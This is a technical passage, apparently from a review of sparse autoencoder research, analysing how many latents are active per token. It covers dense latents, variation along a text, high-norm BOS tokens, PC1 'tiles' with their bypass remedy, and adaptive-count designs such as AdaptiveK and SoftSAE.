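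If latents are active independently of each other, one that is active on 1% of tokens adds 0.01 to the mean count and 0.0099 to the variance. One that is active on 90% adds 0.9 to the mean but only 0.09 to the variance, because it is active on nearly every token. If a dictionary with a mean L0 of 32 had ten latents active on 90% of tokens, they would account for 9 of the 32. The others would add at most 23 to the variance, so the largest possible standard deviation would fall from 5.7 to 4.9. The count would look steadier partly because the same ten latents were active on almost every token.

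Trained dictionaries regularly contain latents this dense. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 JumpReLU dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, it compared six dictionary sizes, from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, all with a mean L0 of around 50. Most latents fired less often in the larger dictionaries, but a cluster of extremely frequent latents remained.

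Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, conclude that dense latents reflect the activations themselves rather than being a by-product of training. They studied layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and counted a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the part of the activations that lies in the span of a dictionary's dense latent directions, then trained a new dictionary on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the span of an equal number of non-dense latents, the new dictionary did learn dense latents. They also found that longer training doesn't reduce the number of dense latents.

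Most of these latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues scored each latent by how closely its encoder and decoder vectors oppose those of some other latent, with 1 meaning exact opposition. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Since a latent's value can't be negative, it takes two latents to cover both sides of one line through activation space.

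A pair like this adds even less variance to the count than two separate dense latents. Suppose each member is active on 45% of tokens and the two are never active together. Their joint count is then 1 on 90% of tokens and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.09. Two independent latents with the same densities would have a joint variance of 0.495. The pair adds nearly a constant to the count, although which member is active can carry a good deal of information about the token.

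The size of this constant part depends on the layer. Sun and colleagues found that the share of dense latents in Gemma 2 2B is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. At layer 25, 21 dense latents, or 20% of all dense latents, promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. This implies about 105 dense latents at that layer, which add at least 10 to mean L0. Dictionaries at different layers can therefore have the same mean L0 but different average numbers of rarer latents active on each token.

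Some dense latents track position in the text. Sun and colleagues projected activations from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens onto each dense latent's direction and correlated the projections with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. They found latents that track position in the sentence or paragraph mainly before layer 10, and latents that track distance from the start of the text at every depth. A latent can track position without changing the count. For example, if it switches on late in a text and its opposite partner switches off, the count stays the same. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse concepts.

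### Reconstruction error along a text

Lieberum and colleagues looked at position directly, but they measured error rather than the count. They computed the reconstruction error separately at each position, leaving out special tokens, for dictionaries of 131,000 latents at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The error starts close to zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens. After that, the curve depends on which part of the model the dictionary describes:

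- For the output of the attention component, which moves information between tokens, the error keeps rising but is nearly flat after about 100 tokens.
- For the output of the MLP, the component that processes each token separately, it peaks at around the tenth token and then declines slightly.
- For the residual stream, it rises throughout and levels off more gradually.

Lieberum and colleagues speculate that attention does more when there is more earlier text to draw on, while MLPs do much local work, such as recognising short word sequences, that needs only a few preceding tokens. Other models, layers and dictionary sizes gave similar curves. The rise in the language model's loss was too noisy to show a robust effect of position, though it appeared slightly lower on the first few tokens.

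A rising error doesn't imply a rising count. Suppose a JumpReLU dictionary has perpendicular directions, and later activations contain three additional components. If reconstructing each component reduces the squared error by more than the penalty λ, the count goes up by three and the error stays the same. If each component is slightly too small for that, the count stays the same and the error goes up. The error could also rise because activations become larger or more varied, since these curves show squared error that is not divided by the variance at each position.

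### Do later activations contain more concepts?

Lubana and colleagues argue that they do. They took activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on a large collection of mixed texts and estimated the intrinsic dimension at each position, which they treat as an approximation of the number of concepts needed to explain the data. To get the estimate at position t, they take the activation at that position in M different texts, scale each to length one, and compute

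dimension at t = (M² − M) / (Σ_a Σ_b c_ab² − M)

Here c_ab is the cosine similarity between the activations from texts a and b. Each activation has a similarity of 1 with itself, so subtracting M leaves only the pairs of different texts. The estimate is therefore 1 divided by the average squared similarity between different texts. It is 1 if every text has the same activation at position t, 100 if the average squared similarity is 0.01, and k if the activations are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions.

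The estimate rises steadily with position. As a control, Lubana and colleagues shuffled the positions within each text, which keeps the activations but destroys their order, and the estimate stayed almost constant. The rise therefore comes from the order of the activations, not from the formula.

Inferring the number of concepts on a token from this dimension is a weaker step, because the estimate compares different texts. Suppose every activation contained one concept, chosen from 10 concepts at the start of a text and from 1,000 later on. The estimate would rise from 10 to 1,000, but a dictionary with one latent per concept would still have one active latent on every token. If every text instead had the same 50 concepts at the same strengths at some position, the estimate there would be 1 and the count would be 50.

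Texts plausibly differ more from one another as they go on, since a model has seen little to tell them apart at the start. That alone would raise the estimate. Each activation may also contain more concepts, but this measurement can't separate the two effects.

Lubana and colleagues also projected the activation at position t onto the space spanned by the activations before it, to measure how much of it the context can account for. With a context of 500 tokens, the projection captured up to 80% of the variance. Part of this comes from having 500 vectors. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance if it were spread evenly. The rest suggests that much of an activation carries over from earlier tokens. This would make the same latents likely to stay active, but it doesn't mean that more of them are active.

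*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* found the same kind of carry-over for single latents of BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries. After a latent becomes active, activations on later tokens keep a larger component along its direction than average. The effect fades more slowly in natural documents than in sequences that join sentences from different documents, so it depends partly on the text staying on one subject. It doesn't necessarily raise the count, since a component can be larger than average and still be below the latent's threshold. If many such components accumulate below their thresholds, the error would rise along a text while the count stayed flat. This would fit Gemma Scope's residual-stream curves, though neither work tested it.

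The paper's own design, the Persistent SAE, has a second count that does grow along a text. It gives each latent a running state that decays at a learned rate and increases whenever the latent is active, and the decoder reconstructs the activation from these states. The limit of 20 active latents per token on average applies only to new activations, so an L0 of 20 does not include states carried over from earlier tokens. In exact arithmetic, a state never returns to zero after its latent has first been active, so the number of nonzero states can only grow until the text ends. In practice, this number levels off during training at a small share of the dictionary. When the decoder may use only 20 states per token, reconstruction quality stays within the range of ordinary SAEs.

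### Does one sparsity rule for all positions fix the count?

The previous section mentioned Lubana and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary SAEs assume the same distribution of counts at every position. They get there by interpreting training as Bayesian inference. The squared error corresponds to how unlikely the activations are given the codes, and the sparsity penalty corresponds to a prior, a statement of which codes are likely before anyone has seen the activations. The penalty is a sum over tokens, and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. The prior therefore treats the tokens as independent draws from one distribution, and the same holds for their counts:

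P(n_1, …, n_T) = P(n_1) × … × P(n_T), with the same P at every position

From this they infer that SAEs assume the number of concepts "remains approximately constant over time". That holds for TopK. For other dictionaries, the assumption is that every count comes from the same distribution, so counts can still differ between tokens. The trained dictionary also doesn't have to follow the prior. Suppose an early activation has 20 components that each reduce the reconstruction loss by more than the sparsity penalty they add, and a later one has 40. A JumpReLU dictionary with a single λ will use 20 latents on the early token and 40 on the later one. BatchTopK can do the same when researchers shuffle activations before training, as Ayonrinde and the Gemma Scope team did. Each batch then contains tokens from many positions, so late tokens can use more of the batch's active latents when early tokens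 use fewer.

A uniform rule helps reconstruction, for the reason the previous section gave for a common threshold, but it could make concepts harder to identify correctly. If activations late in a text do contain more concepts, a weak signal there is more likely to be genuine than an equally weak one near the start. A uniform threshold would then drop too many genuine signals late in the text and keep too many false ones early.

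One of Lubana and colleagues' own experiments allows a rough test of whether a rigid count is to blame for what SAEs miss. They split the activations along a story into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part with about equal energy. They then measured how similar the codes of different dictionaries were to each part, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
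|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, predicted code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, new code | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Temporal Feature Analysis, an alternative to SAEs, predicts part of each activation from the earlier tokens and applies a sparsity limit only to the rest. The three SAEs favor the fast part to almost exactly the same extent, although TopK fixes the count and the others let it vary. This tendency more likely comes from encoding each token without using the earlier ones, which all three do, than from fixing the count. If the fixed count were the cause, BatchTopK should have done better than TopK.

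### When too few latents split up neighbouring points

Lubana and colleagues' other main claim is that a sparsity budget that is too small makes a dictionary use different latents for nearly identical activations. They suppose that the activations near a point lie on a smooth m-dimensional surface. With a fixed set of K active latents, the reconstruction can vary in at most K independent directions. If K is smaller than m, no single set of K latents can follow the surface, so a dictionary that keeps the error low must use different sets for nearby activations. For example, the surface of a ball is two-dimensional, so a single latent can't follow a patch of it.

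The stated result covers K up to and including m, but the proof covers only K smaller than m. The result is false in general for K = m. For example, when activations lie along a straight line, one latent can follow all of them without any switching.

The proof also needs the error to be small compared with the size of the neighbourhood. If two activations are close enough together, a dictionary with an ordinary amount of error can give them the same latents without capturing the difference between them. A tight budget could therefore raise the error instead of changing the latents. Dictionaries may well split smooth shapes into separate pieces in practice, but the proposition doesn't establish how often.

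The rise in intrinsic dimension also doesn't show that K is too small. The proposition concerns m, the number of directions in which activations vary close to one point, while the measurement covers all texts at a given position. Activations that wind along a thin curve through hundreds of dimensions would have a high measured dimension, although m would be 1 everywhere. A variable-count dictionary can also use more latents where m is large, so a mean L0 below m on some tokens doesn't mean that the count on those tokens is too low.

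### Indirect evidence on count by position

L0 rose from 50 to 55 when He and colleagues ran their Llama Scope dictionaries on longer documents, which is a hint that the count rises along a text. If the first 1,024 of the 8,192 tokens still had 50 active latents on average, the remaining tokens must have averaged about 55.7. But long documents may also contain different kinds of text from short ones, which could raise the count at every position.

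If the average count rose evenly from 27 at the start of a text to 37 at the end, a histogram of the counts would barely show the trend. The rise would add 10²/12 (about 8.3) to the variance, which would increase the standard deviation from 5.7 to about 6.4 in a dictionary whose latents are otherwise independent. Averaging the counts separately at each position would show the trend clearly, and needs only the per-token counts already used to compute mean L0.

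## Why do beginning-of-sequence and other high-norm tokens get unusual counts?

The low peak in both published histograms comes from the BOS token, whose activation is many times longer than an ordinary one and identical in every text. Its length produces larger pre-activations, so more latents exceed a fixed threshold. But because the vector never changes, a dictionary can learn its direction and reconstruct it with a single latent.

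### How a token becomes high-norm

A high-norm token's vector is long because a few of its dimensions hold extreme values, known as massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these values arise in Llama and Qwen language models. Each transformer layer has an attention block and an MLP block, and one or two early blocks write the extreme values. The residual stream is a running total, so the values stay there until a few late blocks add values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 56 blocks, blocks 8 and 10 write the values and blocks 54 and 55 cancel them. A dictionary trained on a middle layer therefore receives them at full size.

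The early MLP blocks amplify one direction. For an affected dimension k, the output is approximately

output_k ≈ λ_k (s · h)²

Here h is the token's vector after the model has rescaled it to a standard length, s is a direction that all the affected dimensions share, and λ_k is a large constant. The output grows with the square of the alignment between h and s, so a token that is half as well aligned gets a quarter of the output, and most tokens get almost nothing. The affected dimensions rise together because they share s, and the constants λ_k keep their ratios nearly fixed.

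The first token's vector nearly always lines up with s. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, and in these models that map turns its vector towards s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every vocabulary token at position 0 in seven models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens became high-norm there, but they rarely did at later positions. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. Full stops and line breaks can also become high-norm, because they attend mainly to themselves in early layers and so behave much like a first token.

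The first position matters more than the BOS marker, because in a text without the marker the first word becomes high-norm instead. With the marker, the vector is also exactly the same each time, since the token at position 0 is always the same and nothing comes before it.

Based on figures in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), the high-norm tokens in GPT-2, 1.4% of the total, lie about 3,000 units away from the rest along a single direction. In all other directions together, activations typically vary by about 64 units. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan discarded tokens with norms above 5, 10 or 20 times the median. At layers 7 and 18, all three cut-offs removed the same 0.8% of tokens, so the high-norm tokens at those layers are a separate group with norms more than 20 times the median.

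These long vectors are also nearly constant. The model rescales each vector to a standard length before a block reads it, so when a few dimensions are huge, the others become small. After the early blocks of Llama 2 7B have written the extreme values, the cosine similarity between different high-norm tokens approaches 1. In GPT-2, the size of a token's component along the dominant direction depends almost entirely on the token's position in the text. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's component with the average for its position, the loss rose only from 3.929 to 3.933. When they used the average over all positions, it rose to 4.728.

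### Attention sinks

High-norm tokens are often attention sinks too, meaning that they receive a great deal of attention although they carry little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of attention heads. A common explanation is that each token's attention weights must add up to one. When no earlier token is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere, and a token with a constant vector is a convenient place for it.

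However, sinks don't need massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalization. When they replaced the usual rescaling with a function that acts on each dimension separately, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, while their measure of sink behaviour rose from 46% to 61%. In such a model, the first token's vector would have a much more ordinary norm, so its number of active latents would depend less on the norm and more on how constant the vector is.

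### A longer vector clears more thresholds

In the three-token example from the second section, token 3 has pre-activations of 3.5, 2.5, 1 and 0.5, so two latents are active at a threshold of 2.25. If we make its vector three times as long, the pre-activations become 10.5, 7.5, 3 and 1.5, and three latents are active. This assumes that the encoder's offsets, which don't grow with the vector, are zero. Tripling the vector then has the same effect on the count as dividing the threshold by three. TopK would still keep the same two latents, because multiplying every pre-activation by three doesn't change their order.

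Lengthening the activation vector can greatly increase the number of active latents. A latent whose encoder vector points away from the activation stays inactive at any length, but all the others eventually become active. Suppose that a dictionary has 16,384 latents, that the pre-activations on a token follow a normal distribution around zero, and that 32 of them are above the threshold. If the activation vector were twice as long, about 1,200 would be above it, and at ten times the length about 6,300. Real pre-activations aren't normally distributed, so these numbers only illustrate how steep the rise could be.

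Training should counteract this for tokens that appear often. Suppose that a latent for an unrelated concept has an encoder vector of length one and a cosine similarity of just 0.02 with the BOS direction. On a vector of length 3,000, its pre-activation would be 60. If the latent became active, it would add about 3,600 to the squared error, close to the variance of everything else in a typical GPT-2 activation. BOS occurs in every text, so the loss strongly favors turning encoder vectors away from its direction. This is probably part of why the BOS peak in the BatchTopK histogram is at the low end.

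Training gives a dictionary no such incentive for high-norm tokens if it excludes them. Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 dictionaries without the activations whose norm was more than ten times the median. On tokens below that cut-off, these dictionaries had a normalised error of 0.0930, slightly better than the 0.0944 of ordinary dictionaries. On all tokens together, their error was 3.53, against 0.0043 for the ordinary dictionaries. Always predicting the mean activation would give an error of 1.

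Mean L0 was 64 in both cases because these are TopK dictionaries, whose count can't go above k. A dictionary with a fixed threshold has no such cap. If someone trained one without BOS tokens and then ran it on texts that begin with BOS, the failure could show up in the count as well as in the error.

Ayonrinde scaled every activation to the same length, which removes the effect of norm, so the count of about 10 active latents on BOS in his dictionary must come from the direction of the activation vector.

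### Why one direction takes so many latents

Ayonrinde thought that one latent should be enough for BOS. Delisle and Tan studied what the k latents of a TopK dictionary do on such tokens. They trained TopK dictionaries on the middle layer of ten models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, two Llama 3.1 models, two Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each dictionary had k = 64 and four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. They used five million training activations from Wikipedia texts of at most 128 tokens. For most models, they trained five dictionaries that differed only in their random seed.

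Their analysis uses the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most. The few high-norm tokens have very long activation vectors that point the same way, so they dominate the variance and PC1 roughly matches their direction. PC1 accounts for 70% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B, 97% in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen2.5-7B.

The dictionaries seldom give PC1 a latent of its own, and five of the ten had no latent that pointed closely along it. Instead, each dictionary had between 38 and 106 latents that pointed partly along PC1 and together reconstructed it. Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles. They make up about 1% of the latents in use, and almost none of them reappear when the dictionary is retrained with a different seed.

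The authors also counted the active latents whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is at least 0.01:

| Model | Tokens | Share of tokens | PC1-aligned latents among the 64 | Squared error outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | High-norm | 1.4% | 63.1 | 247 |
| GPT-2 | Ordinary | 98.6% | 2.9 | 576 |
| Pythia-1.4B | High-norm | 2.9% | 62.9 | 159 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary | 97.1% | 1.3 | 385 |
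| Qwen2.5-7B | High-norm | 1.9% | 63.2 | 21,004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 98.1% | 26.9 | 1,167 |

On a high-norm token, 63 of the 64 active latents are at least partly aligned with the dominant direction (PC1), which leaves about one for everything else. Surprisingly, 27 of the 64 active latents on ordinary tokens in Qwen are also PC1-aligned.

The vector's length partly explains the 63. A squared cosine similarity of 0.01 is a cosine similarity of 0.1, so if a latent's encoder vector has length one and points roughly the same way as its decoder direction, a GPT-2 token 3,000 units out along PC1 gives it a pre-activation of about 300. That is more than four times the typical size of the rest of a GPT-2 activation. Even a weakly aligned latent would therefore have a larger pre-activation than the latents that represent the token's other content, and TopK would select it.

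Nothing in the TopK loss discourages this. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many different dictionaries can reconstruct a single direction perfectly. Their construction uses a pair of latents that lean away from PC1 by the same angle θ on opposite sides, so the parts that point away from PC1 cancel. To rebuild a component of size a, each latent needs the value

a / (2 cos θ)

At an angle of 60 degrees, each of the two values is a, so they add up to 2a, whereas a single aligned latent needs only a. TopK doesn't penalize the size of the values, so both solutions have the same loss, but an L1 penalty favours the aligned latent. In line with this, the ReLU dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty learned important latents that reappeared in other runs 95% to 100% of the time, in every model tested.

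The cancellation makes single tiles look very important. Setting one latent of the pair to zero removes half of the PC1 component and leaves the other latent's sideways part uncancelled. The squared error is then a²/(4 cos² θ). At 60 degrees this equals a², the same as removing both latents, and at 70 degrees it is more than twice that. Researchers often rank latents by how much removing each one raises the language model's loss, and in the affected models tiles fill the top of this ranking. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no close match in a dictionary trained from another seed, compared with about 27 expected among 50 latents picked at random.

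Most of this comes from the first token. When Delisle and Tan excluded position 0 from the loss used for ranking, without retraining, the share of GPT-2's top 50 that reappeared rose from 5.5% to 70%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the dictionary has 62 tiles that are active almost only on BOS, nearly the whole budget of 64 for that token.

### Does the count fall when one latent is enough?

In one experiment on GPT-2, Delisle and Tan also tried to remove the tiles by starting training with one latent already pointing along PC1. The median number of tiles fell from 65 to 1, but mean L0 stayed at 63.99. High-norm tokens make up 1.4% of the total and the mean is only 0.01 below 64, so they had at most about one inactive place on average. TopK filled the other places with other latents, and the error outside PC1 rose from 0.149 to 0.165.

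Another experiment added a penalty on the size of the values while keeping TopK. The reproducibility of the top 50 latents rose from 6% to 95%, and mean L0 fell from 64 to 63.47. Even if the whole drop of 0.53 came from the high-norm tokens, which are 1.4% of all tokens, they would still have averaged about 26 active latents (0.53 / 0.014 ≈ 38, and 64 − 38 = 26). So the penalty made the top latents much more reproducible without bringing the count on the first token close to one.

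Variable-count dictionaries could behave differently, because other tokens can use more latents when BOS uses fewer. The incentive is weak, though. In Ayonrinde's texts of 64 tokens, reducing the BOS count from 10 to 1 would give each of the other 63 tokens an extra 0.14 latents on average. When activations keep their original lengths, there is also an incentive to use more latents on BOS. The BOS vector is so long that a small relative error on it is a large absolute one, so a second or third latent may reduce the total error more there than anywhere else in the batch.

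The BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained on GPT-2 had mean L0s of 63.0 and 65.1, respectively. We can't tell from these averages how many latents were active on the first token. But in every model where PC1 accounts for at least 93% of the variance, the top 50 latents in both designs reappeared less often than latents in general. This suggests that these dictionaries, too, often use several latents for the dominant direction.

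### Taking the dominant direction out

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to bypass PC1. They compute the direction, subtract each activation's component along it, train the dictionary on what is left, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents that reappear rises from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 falls by 34% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. When they ran Qwen on the reconstructions, its loss rose 44% less than with the standard dictionary. In eight other models, the improvement was 0.6% to 11%.

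Bypass needs one extra number per token, the size of the PC1 component, which mean L0 doesn't include. A bypass dictionary with k = 64 therefore uses 65 numbers per token. When bypass dictionaries were trained with k = 63 to offset the extra number, between 68% and 80% of the improvement remained in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, and 99.4% remained in Qwen.

For an existing dictionary, they suggest leaving PC1-aligned latents out of the importance ranking. This gives nearly the same reproducibility and also helps when researchers use the ranking to choose latents to edit. With the original ranking, editing five latents from the top 50 never produced the intended change in whether GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen preferred "is" or "are". With the filtered ranking, it did so in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively.

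The problem probably looks more common in this set-up than it would on long documents, because the texts were short paragraphs and first tokens were therefore frequent. The dictionaries were also small, with only 3,072 latents for GPT-2, but doubling that size left the number of tiles at 64. Halving k reduced the number of tiles to 35, and doubling k raised it only to about 70.

Dropping the first token is also not always enough. Leaving out position 0 reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. But the share only falls from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B and stays at 99.7% in Qwen2.5-7B, so these models must have high-norm tokens further along in the text. Llama has them too when it gets no BOS token, with PC1 still at 91% of the variance after position 0 is removed.

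### Chat templates and image patches

Chat models process other recurring tokens, because a chat template wraps each message in special markers that show who is speaking and where a turn begins and ends. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) train dictionaries on conversations in this format. They process each conversation on its own, whereas earlier work joined unrelated texts and cut them into blocks of 2,048 tokens. They also measure reconstruction error on special tokens separately, and find that editing the activations of these tokens through a dictionary can improve the model's answers.

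Processing short conversations separately gives a dictionary more first tokens. A block of 2,048 tokens has one, while ten conversations of about 200 tokens have ten. The template may also open every conversation with the same tokens. Their activations are then identical each time, as on BOS, because a language model's activation depends only on the current and earlier tokens. If a conversation of 100 tokens began with five such tokens, each with one active latent, and had a mean L0 of 32, the other 95 tokens would average about 33.6 active latents. Template markers later in the conversation follow different text each time, so their activations vary.

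Li and colleagues report a log-scaled error of 0.65 for their method and 5.20 for a baseline, which is more than a twentyfold difference even if the logarithm is to base 2. They attribute the difference to attention leaking between unrelated texts in the same block. A few high-norm tokens that the baseline dictionary saw too rarely could also produce a gap that large, as in the GPT-2 experiment without long activations. An average over all tokens can't separate the two explanations.

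Vision transformers, which treat square patches of an image as tokens, also have high-norm tokens, and these tend to lie in plain background areas. Some newer models add register tokens, which don't belong to any part of the image, and the outliers then largely disappear from the patches. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained separate dictionaries on the register tokens and on the 2.37% of patches with the highest norms in DINOv2-small, a model trained on unlabelled images. In both, latents tended to be active somewhat more often than in dictionaries trained on all tokens.

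Mean L0 is the sum of the latent densities, so this is weak evidence of a higher count on these special tokens. It is weak because Varma and colleagues trained a separate dictionary on each kind of token and scaled each set of activations independently. A dictionary trained on all patches could still use few latents on the outliers, as BatchTopK dictionaries do on BOS.

### What one token does to the two averages

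As the first section showed, rare low counts barely change mean L0, but rare high counts can change it a lot. In texts of 128 tokens with a mean L0 of 32, if the BOS token has one active latent, the other tokens average 32.24, less than 1% above the overall mean.

If BOS had 2,000 active latents and the other 127 tokens had 32, mean L0 would be 47.4. In texts of 1,024 tokens it would be 33.9. In general, if one token in T has a count of n and the others average m, then

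mean L0 = m + (n − m)/T

The same formula applies to squared error, but its inputs can be far larger because squared error grows with the square of the vector's length when relative error is fixed. If BOS is 50 times as long as an ordinary activation and has the same relative error, its squared error is 2,500 times as large.

Suppose that ordinary activations have a squared length of 1, a dictionary leaves 20% of that unexplained, and the BOS activation has a squared length of 2,500. A text of 128 tokens then has a total squared length of 127 + 2,500 = 2,627, and the error on ordinary tokens is 127 × 0.2 = 25.4. If the dictionary reconstructs BOS perfectly, the normalised error is 25.4/2,627, or about 1%. If it misses 1% of the squared length of BOS, that adds another 25, so BOS produces about half of the error and the normalised error rises to about 2%. Both figures are far below the 20%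 error on ordinary tokens.

This happens in real dictionaries. Those that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. If w is PC1's share of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs PC1 almost exactly, then

error outside PC1 ≈ total error / (1 − w)

For Qwen, 1 − w is about 0.0011, so the usual figure understates the error on everything else by a factor of about 890. The high-norm tokens also distort the error outside PC1. They are 1.9% of Qwen's tokens and have 64 active latents like all the others, so they contribute 1.9% of mean L0. But their squared error per token outside PC1 is 18 times that of ordinary tokens, so they contribute about a quarter of the total squared error there.

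Text length can also change the measured error. Delisle and Tan evaluated a released Pythia-160M dictionary, limited to 32 active latents per token (k = 32), on chunks of 128 tokens and on contexts of 2,049 tokens. The total error was 2.4% on the short chunks and 11.9% on the long contexts, but the error outside PC1 was about the same (19% and 18%). First tokens are rarer in long contexts, so they mask less of the error on other tokens.

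High-norm tokens can also make a dictionary look worse than it is. The Qwen3-8B dictionaries in Qwen Scope, a public release, were trained on data without extreme activations. At layer 7, with k = 50, the total error is 1.02 on all tokens and 0.24 after removing the 0.8% with the highest norms. At layer 18, however, the same filter raises the error from 0.23 to 0.33.

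## Can a dictionary learn the right count for each input?

TopK fixes the number of active latents, while a threshold lets it vary with the size of the pre-activations. Four recent designs instead compute a count for each input, each using a different criterion for the right number. One bases the count on how difficult the text is, and another on how much each extra latent would reduce the error. A third counts the latents whose scores stand out from the rest, and the fourth counts the latents needed to account for the length of the activation vector.

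### Counting by the difficulty of the text

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, assume that harder texts need more latents. They split a large text collection into passages of 1,024 tokens and had GPT-4.1-mini score each passage's complexity from 0 to 10. The score is a weighted average of six ratings: conceptual density (25%), vocabulary (20%), syntax (20%), specialised knowledge (15%), logical structure (10%) and dependence on outside context (10%).

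They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts the score c from a weighted sum of the entries of the activation on the passage's last token. On Pythia-70M, the predictions for 10,000 test passages had a correlation of 0.72 with GPT-4.1-mini's scores and a typical error of 1.4 points. A small neural network did only slightly better (0.74), which Yao and colleagues take as evidence that the model encodes complexity along a single direction. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation reached 0.81 at layer 22.

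A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, turns the predicted score into a count between 20 and 320:

k = 20 + 300 / (1 + e^(−6(c/10 − 0.5)))

A score of 0 gives a k of 34, a score of 5 gives 170, and a score of 10 gives 306. The dictionary then keeps the k largest pre-activations, as TopK does. This k is only an upper limit. For example, one passage with a k of 298 had 242 active latents.

Errors in the probe's predicted score change the number of latents a passage gets. GPT-4.1-mini scored one of the published example passages 1.2, which would mean about 48 latents. The probe predicted 3.18, so the passage got 95. Near the middle of the curve, an error of 1.4 points changes k, the number of latents, by about 60.

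Yao and colleagues first fit the probe, then train the dictionary with the probe frozen, and finally adjust both together, with a penalty that keeps the probe close to its original weights. They use 250,000 activations in batches of 2,048, so there are only about 122 training steps, and the joint phase is the last 12 or so.

AdaptiveK and seven other designs, including TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, were trained on the same 250,000 activations, with 16,384 latents in each dictionary. At equal mean L0, AdaptiveK had the lowest squared error, the least unexplained variance and the highest cosine similarity to the original activations. Some of the other designs needed more than ten times as many active latents to match it.

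A gap that large may have more to do with the amount of training than with the counts. The sample contains about 15 activations per latent, while the dictionaries released with SAEBench were trained on 500 million tokens. Every design had the same data, so the comparison is fair, but it shows which design learns most from very little data. AdaptiveK's training also includes a small L1 penalty that the standard TopK recipe lacks.

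One of Yao and colleagues' own experiments tests more directly whether matching the count to complexity helps. They changed the steepness of the curve on Gemma 2 2B, which spreads the counts more or less widely around the middle:

| Steepness | Range of k on test passages | Average k | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143–225 | 188 | 0.738 |
| 6 (default) | 96–291 | 214 | 0.743 |
| 12 | 58–315 | 232 | 0.742 |

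If complex passages benefited much from extra latents and simple ones could do without them, a wider spread should reduce the error. The variance explained barely changes, although the average k rises by 44. In a separate experiment, raising the upper limit from 320 to 480 added 99 latents on average and 0.025 to the variance explained. At that rate, 44 extra latents should have added about 0.011 on their own. Yao and colleagues present the flat result as a sign that the method is robust to the setting, but it also suggests that the spread contributes little to AdaptiveK's lead. A cleaner test would give each passage the k of another passage chosen at random. This would keep the average and the spread but remove the link with complexity.

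The dictionary trains only on the last token of each passage, so never on a BOS token or any other token near the start of a text. In an appendix, Yao and colleagues argue that it still works on individual tokens, because they cut passages off at arbitrary points and any token could be the last one of a shorter text. They tested this on Gemma 2 9B at six positions between 10 and 1,000. Cosine similarity stayed between 0.954 and 0.957. The share of variance explained was 79% at position 10 and 82% to 83% at the others, and k rose from 267 to 290.

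This test includes no other dictionary for comparison and measures only reconstruction. It also can't show whether the count suits each token, because the probe was trained to predict one score for a whole passage. In a chemistry paper, a probe that predicted this score perfectly would give a comma the same k as the name of a compound. AdaptiveK therefore adjusts the count mainly between texts, whereas a threshold can also adjust it from one token to the next.

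### Learning the count by gradient descent

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, have no complexity scores. A small neural network with one hidden layer reads the activation and outputs a count between 0 and k_max, which they set to twice the target average k:

k̂ = k_max × sigmoid(network(x))

This network is hard to train because the number of pre-activations kept can be 30 or 31 but nothing in between, so the error has no slope with respect to the count. SoftSAE therefore uses a soft top-k operator, which gives every latent a weight between 0 and 1 and makes the weights add up to k̂. For example, if a token has pre-activations of 5, 4, 3 and 2 and k̂ is 2.3, the weights might be 0.95, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.15. Raising k̂ to 2.4 slightly raises the weights and changes the reconstruction, so the error now has a slope that gradient descent can use to increase the count when that would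 reduce the error.

Left alone, the network would always ask for more latents. The loss therefore includes a penalty on the average count in the batch:

penalty = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(β(mean k̂ − k)))

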